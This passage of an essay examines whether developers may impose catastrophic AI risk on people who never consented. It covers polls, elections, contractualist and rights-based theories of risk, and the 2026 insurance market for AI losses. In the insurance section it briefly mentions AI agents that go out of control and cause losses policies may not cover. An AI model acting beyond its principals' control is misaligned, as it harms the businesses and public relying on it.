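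Sampling error is a smaller worry, since a random sample of 2,000 people gives results within about two percentage points of the whole population's answer 19 times out of 20. But even an accurate poll is not a form of consent. Respondents know that nothing will happen because of their answers, and they cannot waive anyone else's rights. If 95 percent of a perfectly representative sample welcomed the risk, the other 5 percent and the people they represent would still have refused it.

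Polls are more useful for testing a claim that the public has already agreed to the risk. A company that makes this claim needs widespread agreement, which these results suggest it lacks. Samuel reports that polling shows most Americans do not want AI that outstrips humans, and thinks voters should set the general direction of policy and leave the details to experts. Even that would require voters to make a choice that binds the government.

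### Consent by vote

Häggström concludes from Hansson's dilemma that the medical idea of informed consent is poorly suited to society-wide risks. But he thinks AI companies still need "democratically legitimate collective consent" to proceed, because their plans would disrupt every part of the labor market and transform society even if nobody dies. He thinks this would take elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters are well informed about it, and in August 2025 he saw neither condition being met.

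Opposition to AI has grown since then, but much of it is not about catastrophic risk. In the same September 2026 podcast, the host, Nate Hagens, said that Americans who boycott data centers mostly object to higher electricity prices and local water use, and Yampolskiy agreed that their reasons were completely different from his own. A candidate who wins by opposing a data center has no mandate on the risk of extinction. A law about AI does not necessarily express consent to the risk either. California's law on catastrophic risk requires large developers to publish how they manage the danger, but it does not specify how much danger Californians have agreed to bear.

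A vote could give the losing side a reason to accept the result, which polls and purchases cannot do. If the narrow majority in Wolfenschiessen that first accepted the repository had done so in a binding vote, almost half the village would have lived beside the waste after voting against it. Those opponents would not have consented as a patient does, but they would have had a chance to persuade their neighbors and an equal share in the decision. Many people think this is enough for a government to build a road or change a speed limit.

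Whether an election can authorize the development of advanced AI depends partly on what kind of activity it is. *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, treats generative AI as an experiment across the whole of society, in which current rules make the subjects responsible for their own safety. A majority may not vote to enroll a minority in a medical experiment. The Nuremberg Code, which judges drew up after the trial of Nazi doctors, makes each subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). An election can therefore authorize AI development if it is more like building roads, but not if it is an experiment in this sense.

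Neither medical research nor a new road is a close comparison. Medical researchers use particular people to gain knowledge that mostly benefits others, while everyone would share a risk of extinction and many would share the gains from AI. A new road doesn't risk everyone's life at once. The road comparison seems closer for ordinary accidents, such as the one involving the water plant, and a majority's authority becomes more doubtful as the danger grows. People who were outvoted would also keep their claims to compensation, since they never gave them up.

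Critics ask who gave OpenAI and Google the right to release language models. Aaronson answers that nobody gave earlier inventors the right to release the printing press, cars or the internet. Samuel replies that those inventions did not threaten to wipe out humanity, and that consulting the public was hard before mass communication. Governments have negotiated treaties over the few technologies that did pose such a threat, including nuclear and biological weapons. Aaronson also asks what right anyone has to take AI away now that people have seen what it can do. This is a fair question, because a ban would harm people who never agreed to it, including patients AI might have saved. Releasing AI and banning it therefore both need public authority, though only release carries a risk of extinction from AI.

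AI companies have sometimes promised the public a role. Altman told The New Yorker in 2016 that OpenAI was planning a way for much of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board, as quoted in Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*. The article accuses OpenAI and Anthropic of never asking people whether they wanted AI chatbots. The charge is fair, but it leaves out that both companies have consulted the public on narrower matters. In 2023, for instance, Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans which principles a chatbot should follow. The participants could influence how the system behaved but could not decide whether anyone should build it.

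### People without a vote

Yampolskiy says that only the United States and China are training the most powerful models. About 3 percent of the world's people are eligible to vote in American national elections, and China's citizens do not choose their leaders in competitive elections. A perfectly informed American electorate could consent for Americans in the way Häggström describes, but a farmer in Malawi, like a villager living downwind of a repository in the next canton, would be exposed to the risk without having had any part in the decision.

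Governments usually use treaties to agree on matters that affect people in more than one country. Samuel cites the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which bars nations from stationing nuclear weapons in space, and quotes the Roman proverb "What touches all should be decided by all." A treaty on AI could give Malawi's government a say, but Hansson's dilemma would then apply to states. If each of nearly 200 governments had a veto, any one of them could block the rest, and if none did, some countries would face a risk their governments had rejected. Many governments also have a poor claim to speak for their people.

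Roughly three in ten people alive are under 18 and cannot vote in most countries. Parents ordinarily consent for their children, as the passenger in Häggström's taxi answers for his family, but only within limits. US research rules let parents enroll a child in a risky study if she is likely to benefit from it herself. Otherwise, the risk must generally be no more than slightly above minimal. A parent might argue that advanced AI is likely to benefit her child, who has more years ahead to enjoy the cures it may bring. But the child also has more years to lose, and a parent who disagreed could not withdraw her from the risk.

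Future people cannot consent to anything, and who they are will depend partly on what people now decide. Häggström cites an estimate by Bostrom that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth. If so, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would mean an expected loss of 10 billion future lives, more than the number of people alive today. Häggström has come to regard such calculations as an impractical detour, since the danger to people now living is reason enough to act. The calculations also do not show that anyone has consented to the risk. A decision to stop developing AI would shape future people's lives without their consent too, so the lack of consent does not favor either choice. The living have to decide for future people, much as a guardian decides for an infant, and cannot defend a bad decision by claiming that future people agreed to it.

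## Can a risk be justified to people who never agreed to it?

A guardian cannot ask an infant to consent to a decision, but should be able to defend it to her when she grows up. Many philosophers apply a similar standard to risks imposed on adults. If every exposed person had a veto, almost no large project would go ahead, so these philosophers ask instead whether those who impose a risk can justify it to each person who bears it, including people who would have refused.

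Adding up costs and benefits does not meet this standard. BMJ's *Covid-19 and the ethics of risk* (2020) points out that a policy can have large total benefits even if an already privileged group receives all of them and poorer people bear all the costs. *So severe and close restraint* sets out the case of critics of cost-benefit analysis, who object that nobody could justify such a policy to the people it sacrifices.

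### Principles that nobody could reasonably reject

The main theory built on this standard is contractualism, which the philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). On his view, an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. People can object to a principle only on their own behalf, so nobody may add up the complaints of a group. An objection fails if every alternative would burden someone else much more.

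In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer (2025) gives the example of killing a man named Bob to spare ten million people slight discomfort. Bob would lose his life, and none of the ten million has a complaint nearly as strong as his. Killing him is therefore wrong, and it would still be wrong if it spared ten billion people.

Reasonable rejection is different from a veto. Contractualists consider what people in a certain position generally have reason to want, such as keeping their limbs or choosing their friends freely, and not what particular individuals would say. Someone who would refuse to live in a world with chatbots at any level of risk may therefore have no reasonable objection to them. A principle that exposes people to grave danger for trivial gains can be reasonably rejected even if a daredevil would gladly accept it.

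### Two ways to count a risk

Scanlon's theory is easiest to apply when everyone knows what an act will do. It is harder to apply to air travel, because parts occasionally fall off planes and injure people on the ground, some of whom never fly. Each person on the ground faces only a tiny risk, but someone will eventually be badly hurt.

Ex ante contractualists, including Johann Frick, Rahul Kumar and Aaron James, judge each person's complaint by her prospects before the risk is taken, discounting the injury by how unlikely she is to suffer it. A tiny chance of losing an arm is a smaller burden than never being able to fly, so people on the ground could not reasonably reject air travel.

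Ex post contractualists, such as Sophia Reibetanz, do not discount a person's complaint for the low probability that she will be harmed. They hold that if accepting a principle will foreseeably injure someone, her complaint should reflect "the full magnitude of the harm or benefit", even though nobody yet knows who she is. Someone who will lose an arm in a plane accident could therefore reject a principle that permits air travel, because losing an arm is worse than losing the chance to fly. Despite the Latin name, ex post contractualists also make their judgment before anything has happened.

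Frick argues for discounting with the case of a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves every child but paralyzes one of each child's legs. A second gives each child an independent 99.9 percent chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1 percent chance of dying. A doctor who cared only about one child, Ann, would give her the second. If a healthy life is worth 10 to Ann, a life with a paralyzed leg 8 and death 0, the second vaccine has an expected value of 9.99, compared with 8 for the first. The same is true for every other child, so the doctor can tell each of them that she did what was best for that child. Yet about a thousand children will die, so ex post contractualists would have to choose the first vaccine.

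Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, replies that the argument gives too much weight to ignorance. In his example, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of which is weaker than the rest. You must let him either kill the hostage in the weak box or fire at the other 25, who will survive but be disfigured, with lives worth 9.5 instead of 10. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists of both kinds agree that you should save her. But if the boxes are opaque, each hostage has an expected value of about 9.62 if the one in the weak box is killed and 9.52 if the other 25 are disfigured, so Frick's method favors letting the one die. Rüger sees no reason why making the glass opaque should change what you ought to do.

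A defender of Frick could answer that all 26 hostages, knowing no more than you do, would want you to take the first option. This is a good answer, but it relies on what the hostages would agree to while ignorant. John Broome objected to relying on this when he imagined a computer that had already put a victim's name in a sealed box.

*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints only for objective chance, not for uncertainty due to missing information. This distinction could matter a great deal for AI. When a developer estimates a 1 percent chance of disaster, the uncertainty may be about whether a finished model already has a dangerous flaw, which is closer to missing information than to the chance involved in a coin toss.

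### What airlines would owe Jeb

Endörfer argues that a serious drawback of ex ante contractualism is that it cannot explain why society must properly compensate people injured by a useful but risky activity. He borrows a case from Kumar in which Jeb, an Amish farmer who gets no benefit from air travel, lives under a busy flight path. Ten million people are in the same position, and each has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of being hit by debris. About ten of them will be hit, and if the risks are independent, there is only about one chance in 22,000 that nobody will be. Debris falls on Jeb while he is working in his field, and he loses an arm.

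Suppose airlines have already taken every useful precaution. Society could ban flying, allow it without compensation, or allow it and compensate the injured. Ex ante and ex post contractualists both prefer allowing flying with compensation to allowing it without, because compensation improves Jeb's prospects beforehand and his situation afterwards. For ex post contractualists, the payment must also be large enough to make up for most of the injury. Otherwise Jeb's complaint would still be stronger than the complaint of anyone a ban would keep from flying, and they would favor the ban.

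Endörfer stipulates that $500,000 would fully make up for Jeb's injury. Airlines could pay that sum to each person who is hit, or they could pay all ten million people 50 cents in advance and give the injured nothing more. Either scheme would cost about $5 million and be worth 50 cents to each person beforehand. If airlines raised the advance payment to $1, a person who cared only about the average payoff would prefer it. An ex ante contractualist would have to tell Jeb, after he had lost his arm, that the dollar was all he was owed. Endörfer calls this the callousness objection.

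He considers four replies. The first is that people have a duty to help anyone who is badly hurt if they can do so with little sacrifice. If the duty covers only stopping the bleeding and driving Jeb to the hospital, it leaves him far worse off than he needs to be. If it covers $500,000 of help, Jeb no longer has a decisive complaint after the accident either. Ex post contractualists could then allow flying too, and their rivals would lose the advantage of being less restrictive.

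The philosopher Yunmeng Cai also replies that a guarantee of compensation spares everyone under the flight path the fear of ending up injured and unpaid. Endörfer doubts that a one-in-a-million risk causes much fear, and says a slightly larger payment in advance could make up for it. He also rejects the suggestion that airlines pay people both in advance and after an injury. Judged beforehand, paying 50 cents to everyone and $500,000 to the injured is worth $1 to each person, so a plain payment of $1 would be just as good.

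The most promising reply is that people dislike risk and would rather be insured. Endörfer answers that some unconditional payment, perhaps $10,000, would still persuade them to give up the insurance. Paying that to ten million people would cost $100 billion, while compensating the ten who are hurt would cost $5 million. But contractualists do not add up small burdens. If a billion passengers shared the bill, each would pay $100 instead of half a cent, and perhaps none of them would have a serious complaint. Few governments would choose such a wasteful scheme, so the objection applies mainly to the reasons ex ante contractualists can give, rather than to the policies they are likely to support.

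The objection is weaker if Jeb could have used his 50 cents to buy a $500,000 policy. He would then have had a real chance to protect himself, as in Dworkin's argument about the two men who might go blind. But many Amish reject commercial insurance on religious grounds. Even if Jeb had turned it down for a worse reason, he would have gambled only with his own money, and he still would not have chosen to have planes fly over his farm.

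Compensation after loss has the same structure as liability insurance, as Endörfer notes, because someone other than the victim pays for the cover. On the ex post version, such cover can turn a risk that people could reject into one that they could not, but only if it is sufficient. In the water-plant case, the developer and its insurer together could not pay all the damages, so the townspeople could reject a principle that allowed companies to release dangerous models with so little money available for compensation. With full cover, those whose injuries money could make up for would no longer have a decisive reason to object, although they still would not have consented.

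### Cai's compensation principle

Cai argues in *Just Social Risk Imposition and the Demand for Fair Risk Sharing* (2022) that a society may impose a risk only if it guarantees compensation to those harmed. The payment must reduce their harm by a reasonable amount, which is less than Endörfer would usually require. Everyone who benefits from the risk should share the cost. Cai sees this as a case for social insurance because many of the dangers it covers result from how a society has chosen to organize itself.

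If everyone who gains from a risky activity owed a share of the cost of its harms, air passengers would owe something as well as airlines, and the businesses and individual users who gain from AI models would owe something as well as developers. This seems fair, but it would reduce the share that falls on the companies best placed to prevent the harm.

Cai starts from the idea that people can reject a risk if a similar benefit is available at a lower risk. Endörfer accepts the principle but thinks ex ante contractualists cannot justify it, since a larger payment in advance could always replace the guarantee.

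### When payment is impossible or not enough

Contractualists think that a willingness to pay for the harm cannot justify some risks. If it always could, compensation would be "nothing but a price attached to the pursuit of one's own ends", as Endörfer quotes the philosopher Peter Railton. Endörfer imagines a rule that lets anyone point a revolver with five of its six chambers loaded at a stranger's legs and pull the trigger, as long as he pays for any injury. Even if the payment fully repaired the harm, people could reject the rule because of what it would allow others to do to them. Contractualists count stigma, discrimination and threats to autonomy as similar grounds for rejection.

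Compensation can also cost so much that the people who must pay for it have a strong complaint of their own. Endörfer thinks society should usually prohibit the activity in that case.

The hardest cases are deaths, which are irreplaceable losses. If falling debris kills Jeb, no payment can reduce his complaint. Endörfer allows an exception when a ban would cause harms of the same kind to more people. Ambulances that run red lights sometimes kill pedestrians, but society may allow this if two patients would die for each pedestrian saved by stopping at every light. It may not allow it for delivering cold medicine, because a cold is not the same kind of harm as death.

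That excuse does not apply to air travel if passengers would lose nothing comparable to a life by giving it up. Endörfer accepts that society should then prohibit flying unless there is some special justification for it. He suggests that perhaps planes should not fly over homes and governments should not set speed limits that are almost certain to result in a death. He finds these restrictions less troubling than generally permitting people to cause foreseeable, irreversible harm for the sake of much less important goods.

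This is a lot to give up, because almost any large industry will eventually kill someone. But the exception for comparable harms may cover more than Endörfer's examples suggest. Hospitals, food supplies and emergency services depend on roads and factories, so banning roads and factories would also cause deaths. A developer could make the same argument if its models helped doctors prevent more deaths than the models caused. It could not rely on cheaper software or higher profits, since nobody dies from going without them.

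### Eight billion people at one in a million each

Suppose a new AI system either exposes each of eight billion people to an independent one-in-a-million risk of death or creates a single one-in-a-million risk that everyone dies. As before, each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Applying the two versions of contractualism to these cases is an inference from their principles, not a claim that Endörfer or Frick makes.

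| | Independent risks | One shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Most likely result | About 8,000 die | Nobody dies |
| Chance that anyone dies | Practically 100% | One in a million |
| Strongest complaint, ex ante | A one-in-a-million chance of death | A one-in-a-million chance of death |
| Strongest complaint, ex post | A death | A one-in-a-million chance of death |

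Ex ante contractualists have no obvious reason to treat the two cases differently, because if the system gives each person even modest benefits, no one could reasonably reject either risk.

Ex post contractualists do distinguish independent risks from shared ones, but surprisingly, they may be more lenient about shared ones. With independent risks, they can foresee that people will die. Those people have full complaints, which only comparable benefits, such as lives saved, could answer. With a shared risk, there will very probably be no victims. Endörfer says that when no harm is foreseeable, even ex post contractualists may discount complaints by the probability of harm. So they would forbid a system whose independent risks were expected to kill 8,000 people, yet might permit one with a small chance of killing everyone.

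The result depends on where Endörfer sets the threshold. He says a harm is foreseeable if the chance of at least one victim is close to 100 percent, and gives as a rough guide a risk of 1/n to each of n people. These differ slightly, because when the risks are independent, a 1/n risk produces at least one victim only about 63 percent of the time. But even a threshold of 63 or 20 percent would not include a shared risk of one in a million. Lowering it far enough to include that risk would also forbid many harmless activities.

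For a completely shared risk, the two versions therefore agree until the danger becomes very large, but they may agree that the risk is impermissible. At a 10 percent chance of extinction, each person's discounted complaint would be a one-in-ten chance of death, which most people would consider a grave burden. Contractualists also judge general principles rather than single acts. If the risk stayed the same, a principle that permitted a 2 percent risk of extinction with each new model would make extinction almost certain over enough releases. The deaths would then be foreseeable, and anyone could reject the principle with an undiscounted complaint.

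Someone who thinks extinction is much worse than 8,000 deaths will still think the theory has missed something. In *Catastrophic Risk*, Stefánsson describes a definition by the decision theorist Ralph Keeney, under which a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths is more catastrophic than one certain death, although the expected number of deaths is the same. The shared risk is far more catastrophic in this sense. In Stefánsson's own example, a remote village has only two doctors. A 50 percent chance that both will die, and otherwise neither, is worse for the village than the certainty that exactly one will, even though each doctor's risk is 50 percent either way.

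Concern for equality supports the opposite ranking. Bovens (2014), in *Evaluating risky prospects*, compares dangers that strike everyone together with dangers that strike people separately. An official who wants to avoid a catastrophe would deal with the shared danger first, while one who dislikes inequality would start with the separate dangers, because they always leave some people much worse off than others. Bovens suggests that avoiding catastrophe may matter more when the worst outcome is death, and avoiding inequality may matter more when it is a ruinous medical bill. Adler and Sanchirico (2006), in *Inequality and Uncertainty*, argue that officials who care about equality should look at how people actually end up, not only at their prospects. This approach is attractive for most policies, but extinction would leave no inequality for officials to consider.

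Contractualists struggle to account for catastrophe because they allow only personal objections, and the end of humanity is not a loss to any one person in the way that her own death is. They could reply that most people have personal reasons to care about it. A mother wants her children to outlive her, and a scientist wants others to continue her work. If everyone might die together, each person could therefore lose more than her own life, which strengthens her objection. This reply has merit, but on this view the end of humanity matters only because it affects the interests of people who are alive to care.

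The example also assumes that everyone knows the odds. Stefánsson thinks experts' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI are little more than guesses, and that it may be unwise to base decisions on them. If so, ex ante contractualists do not know how much to discount, and ex post contractualists cannot tell whether the harm is foreseeable. Stefánsson mentions cautious responses, such as waiting for better evidence or keeping options open. Both can be easier to justify to the people exposed than a precise discount based on a guess.

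### Rights against risk

Other philosophers begin with rights. Judith Jarvis Thomson distinguished infringing a right from violating it. A hiker caught in a blizzard may break into a stranger's cabin to survive. The hiker infringes the owner's rights but does not violate them, because she acts permissibly, and many people think she should pay for the damage. If people have a right against being put at risk, a developer might likewise be justified in infringing it and still owe them something.

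Almost everything people do infringes a right not to be exposed to risk. Even lighting a gas stove puts the neighbors at some tiny risk. If the right covers all risks, it is hard to see how anyone could act without first paying or apologizing to a great many people. If it covers only high risks, someone has to decide what counts as high. It also matters whether "high" refers to the risk to each person or to the total harm. An activity that creates a one-in-a-million risk for each of eight billion people seems trivial when judged by individual risk but terrible when judged by total harm.

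David McCarthy uses the idea that people have rights against being put at risk to rethink liability. Usually a company owes a person damages only if it harmed her, and often only if it was also at fault. McCarthy argues that whether someone is liable, and for how much, should depend centrally on the risk they imposed. On such a view, a developer could owe something to everyone it endangers, even if nothing goes wrong. People could then be paid before an extinction, after which no court would exist to award damages. But when the risk to each person is small, so is the payment.

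John Oberdiek argues that imposing a risk can wrong people even if no harm results, because it takes away safe options. A trap on a path, for example, prevents a walker from using the path safely, whether or not she steps on it. In *Risk and justice*, Cai (2023) similarly argues that subjecting people to risk sets back their basic interest in autonomy. The idea fits a shared risk from AI unusually well, since there is no safe place to live. It is less convincing for tiny risks, because a one-in-a-million danger leaves nearly all of a person's options as safe as they were. Oberdiek's account also implies that payment is an incomplete remedy, because a walker paid for the trap still cannot use the path safely.

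*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that the human right to life obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, even though nobody knows its probability. Such a duty would require governments to act before any harm occurs, which liability alone does not.

### Hansson's fair exchange of risks

Sven Ove Hansson posed the dilemma about vetoes that makes informed consent hard to apply to large groups. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), he starts from a right not to be exposed to risk. He holds that other considerations override this right if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

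Driving is the simplest example. Each driver puts others in danger, and each gains from a system in which the others may do the same. A pedestrian who never drives can also be part of this exchange if she relies on buses, deliveries and ambulances. The system as a whole must be good for her, though she need not benefit from every car that passes her.

Hansson's test is stricter than Posner's argument that people who gain on average have already been compensated, because it also requires the system to be fair. Suppose AI makes the woman in the town $200 a year better off through cheaper services, while exposing her to a danger she would accept for $50. She gains, but if the developer makes billions and leaves her to pay her own medical bills after the attack on the water plant, she can still object that she received a poor share. Liability insurance could help a system pass the test by protecting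 her from part of the cost of bad luck, but it would not be enough if the benefits never reached her.

Hansson's proposal seems closer to how people judge everyday dangers than either version of contractualism, but reasonable people could still disagree about whether a system is fair, or even about what belongs to it. For example, a farmer in Malawi might gain from AI-designed medicines while facing a risk created by companies he cannot sue. He may be better off overall if the medicines count as part of the same system, but if they are only a hope for the future, he is bearing a risk now for a benefit that may never come.

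*Risk, Precaution, Responsibility, and Equal Concern* argues that compensation can correct an unfair distribution of risk when the harm is reversible, but that society must regulate risks of irreversible harm fairly in advance. It allows that people may count as having consented to a risk if the risk is well understood and background conditions are fully fair. Catastrophic AI risk meets neither condition today, since experts disagree widely about the danger and wealth and power are very unequally distributed.

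### Deciding, profiting and being exposed

A risk involves three roles: some people decide whether to run it, some benefit, and some are exposed. A mountaineer has all three roles. In the water-plant case, the developer decides and profits, its customers benefit, and the woman in the town is exposed. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) use these roles in *Ethical risk for AI* to explain how AI can put people at risk of domination, which means being subject to others' power without having a say in how they use it. One of their examples is a self-driving taxi on public roads, where the people it puts at risk depend on decisions that others make about the system.

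A slave whose master is kind may never be injured, but he is still dominated because he depends on the master's goodwill. Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, argue that imposing a risk can likewise wrong people by dominating them, even if it never harms them. A developer might test its models thoroughly and buy generous insurance, but the exposed people would still depend on it to keep doing so, because it could reduce the cover next year without asking them.

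The objection still applies to extinction, even though the developer's own staff would die too. That risk gives them a reason to be careful that the owner of a distant factory lacks. But the driver in Häggström's taxi would also die if his jump failed, and his passengers still have no control over whether he attempts it.

Such dependence is not always wrong. Airline passengers depend on engineers they will never meet, and most passengers do not feel dominated. The engineers answer to regulators and courts, and voters can change the rules. Compulsory insurance could be part of such a system if the law set its terms and the people exposed to the risk could challenge them. This would limit what the developer may decide alone, and so reduce domination. An insurer's payout after an accident would not do that by itself.

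### The case for imposing risks without compensation

The views discussed so far face a common objection that they either forbid too much or end up weighing total benefits against total harms. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that many contractualist principles are in fact forms of such aggregation. The rest, Fried argues, work only in a few odd cases and would rule out all action if people applied them to ordinary conduct that imposes some risk on others.

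Utilitarians avoid the problem by adding up everyone's gains and losses. They hold that a large enough benefit to some people can justify a disadvantage to others, even if no one compensates the losers. A drawback of this approach, according to the encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics*, is that it makes no moral distinction between risking one's own life for a gain and risking someone else's for the same gain.

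But one can accept large uncompensated risks without being a utilitarian. When everyone shares the benefits, each exposed person may be better off with the risk than without it. This is how Frick defends the more dangerous vaccine, and how James defends ambulances that ignore traffic rules, since most people may one day need to reach a hospital quickly. The same could be true of AI. About 60 million people die each year, so if AI reduced everyone's risk of death by 0.02 percent, it would prevent about 12,000 deaths a year, more than enough to offset the 8,000 in the example. Each person would be slightly safer overall, and society would not owe them compensation.

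This is a strong argument for imposing some risks, including deadly ones, but a weaker one against compensating the people who are hurt. If 12,000 people live because of AI and a flaw in a medical system leaves one woman disabled, paying for her care would cost the others almost nothing. She could accept that society was right to use the technology and still reasonably reject a rule that made her pay for that care herself.

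Compensation could stop a useful technology if it were very expensive or if victims had to prove complicated claims in court. A government might then do more good by spending the money on prevention. That would justify limiting payments because of their cost, but it would not show that the victims had already received their share. The woman could be left unable to work even if AI made all her neighbors safer.

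The argument also depends on the benefits being real and widely shared. Officials can count the lives that ambulances save and the pedestrians they kill, but they cannot yet do this for an AI system that might cure many diseases or kill everyone. The people most confident about the benefits often stand to profit from them. Even if the average person would benefit, someone with little access to new medicine may gain too little to justify the risk to her. She would have a good reason to reject it, even if most people were right to welcome it.

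## Which catastrophic AI losses will insurers cover today?

In late 2026, insurers cover many ordinary losses from AI but only a small part of a catastrophic one. Specialist policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, and OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million. California's law treats an AI incident as catastrophic if it causes more than $1 billion in property damage, which is well above all of these sums. These limits matter because if a company can justify a risk only by being able to compensate the people it might hurt, someone must have enough money to pay them.

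### Testing AI catastrophe against the criteria

Insurers often judge new risks by criteria that the actuary Baruch Berliner published in 1982. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) condenses them into six. Four describe what makes house fires easy to insure: losses are accidental, losses are independent, insurers can estimate their probability and size, and customers can afford the premium. The other two are a ceiling on the total loss and little moral hazard, which here includes deliberately causing losses.

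Leung and colleagues scored several AI risks against these criteria. An invented answer from one company's chatbot met all six, while the failure of a model used by thousands of businesses fully met only two.

| Criterion | False answer from one system | Failure of a widely used model |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental loss | Met | Met |
| Assessable probability and size | Met | Partly met |
| Independent losses | Met | Not met |
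| Bounded maximum loss | Met | Not met |
| Affordable premium | Met | Not met |
| Little moral hazard | Met | Met |

A loss can be accidental for the policyholder even if somebody else caused it on purpose, as when a stranger burns down the policyholder's shop. The attack on the water plant would therefore meet the first criterion for the developer, provided the developer had not expected it.

The odds are much harder to assess. Model providers publish accounts of past failures, but large failures are rare, and insurers have no data yet from an AI catastrophe. Developers also restrict access to some of their most capable models. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers have to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

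A policy limit caps what an insurer pays on each policy, but not how many policies it has to pay at once. Suppose 10,000 businesses each hold a $5 million policy and depend on the same model. If a fault in the model leads to a full payout on every policy, insurers owe $50 billion.

The same example shows why the premium becomes unaffordable. If the chance of such a failure is 1 percent a year, the expected loss is $500 million a year, or $50,000 per business. But insurers must have $50 billion available in case it happens. If investors want an extra 8 percent a year for putting that money at risk, total premiums rise by $4 billion a year. Each business must then pay $450,000 a year for $5 million of cover, and most would rather go without.

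Leung and colleagues see little moral hazard here because the businesses buying the insurance do not control the model. That reasoning doesn't apply to a policy sold to the developer, which decides how much to test its model and when to release it. The developer also knows far more about the model than the insurer. CSIS regards this information gap as the most fundamental obstacle, because the riskiest customers may be the keenest to buy cover and the insurer cannot tell which they are.

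The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, reached a similar result in October 2025 using a nine-criterion version of Berliner's test. It judged that generative AI violated three criteria, including the one on maximum loss, and posed significant difficulty on five more. It also found the average loss hard to estimate. According to CSIS, Air Canada lost 812 Canadian dollars over a chatbot's inaccurate answer, and the engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to a fraud that used AI-generated fake video of its executives.

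### Express cover, silence and exclusion

A policy can expressly cover an AI loss, exclude it, or leave the question open by not mentioning AI. Leung and colleagues compared 55 threats from AI with 26 insurance products and exclusion forms, using material public in May 2026. Insurers had taken some position on 461 of the 1,430 combinations. Of those, about 53 percent were expressly covered, 28 percent were not mentioned, and 20 percent were excluded.

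These figures make cover look broader than it is. Leung and colleagues usually had to rely on product descriptions rather than signed contracts, so they treat the share with express cover as an upper bound. They also took most of their 55 threats from software security catalogs and classed only one, the reliance of many businesses on a few models, as systemic. None of the products covers the losses this reliance causes across many policyholders at once.

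Express cover is most common for ordinary business losses, such as false answers, copyright infringement, leaked data and biased decisions. It does not closely match how often each problem occurs. None of the 3,054 AI incidents in a companion study was attributed to model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, although seven products cover it. Only three cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem. Drift may be easier to insure because a contract can specify the accuracy a system must maintain.

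If a policy doesn't say whether it covers a kind of harm, a business can't be sure it is covered until a court decides. CSIS gives the example of Meta, which bought liability policies before thousands of people sued it over social media addiction. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of the insurers had no duty to defend the company. Cover is similarly uncertain for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Some cyber policies refer to the actions of a "user". If that means an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover losses caused by an agent that goes out of control.

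Insurers had the same problem with computer attacks and called it silent cyber risk. After the NotPetya attack of 2017 spread through companies around the world, the insurance market Lloyd's of London began requiring its members to state whether each policy covered cyber losses. Some businesses lost cover they thought they had, but at least found out before making a claim. CSIS wants American insurers to make a similar declaration about AI.

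### Insurance for businesses that use AI

Most businesses that deploy AI still rely on general policies written with other risks in mind. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, wrote optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect for general liability policies on January 1, 2026. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that have filed for AI exclusions, and cites reporting by The Information that state regulators had approved over 80 percent of the requests from subsidiaries of large insurers.

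An insurer with permission to exclude AI might not use it. AIG, for instance, has said it has no current plans to apply its exclusion. So the filings are better evidence of what insurers fear than of how many customers have lost cover.

Some exclusions are worded very broadly. One from the insurer W. R. Berkley applies to claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Suppose the operator of the water plant had a policy with this wording, and the townspeople's lawyers alleged that the plant's AI monitoring system should have caught the attack. That allegation alone would allow the insurer to refuse to pay, even if the system had worked perfectly.

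The Geneva Association's review of ordinary business insurance looks bleaker than Leung and colleagues' results. It checked 14 AI risks against eight common kinds of policy and marked 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. The two results are compatible because Leung and colleagues included 14 products designed or adapted for AI. The 90 also probably include many combinations that insurers never covered, even without AI, such as patent claims under an employment policy. Most importantly for a catastrophe, cover for injuries and physical damage caused by AI defects was still available under general and product liability policies. But insurers can now use the January exclusions in general liability policies.

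A business can buy specialist cover to fill some of the gaps. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold a policy that pays when an AI system performs worse than an agreed standard. Armilla offers up to $25 million for errors and failures by AI systems, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offers up to $50 million. The larger policy would pay at most 5 percent of a $1 billion loss. Some of these products also exclude the businesses most likely to need them. AXA XL's extension to its cyber policy covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not those that use a service such as ChatGPT.

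Cover is scarce even though companies want it. In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 people who buy insurance for companies, more than 90 percent wanted cover for AI risks, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10 percent more for it.

The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think the alarm is overdone. They point out that existing policies cover some AI claims, and they expect a dedicated market to develop as one did for cyber risk. They may well be right about chatbot errors and data leaks, which resemble losses insurers already handle. Their evidence is much weaker for a catastrophe, because paying many small claims does not prepare an insurer for thousands of large ones on the same day. CSIS is more pessimistic, and its paper proposes, as part of a remedy, licensing independent bodies to verify AI systems. The nonprofit Fathom, which sponsored the paper,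 developed that idea.

### Insurance for developers

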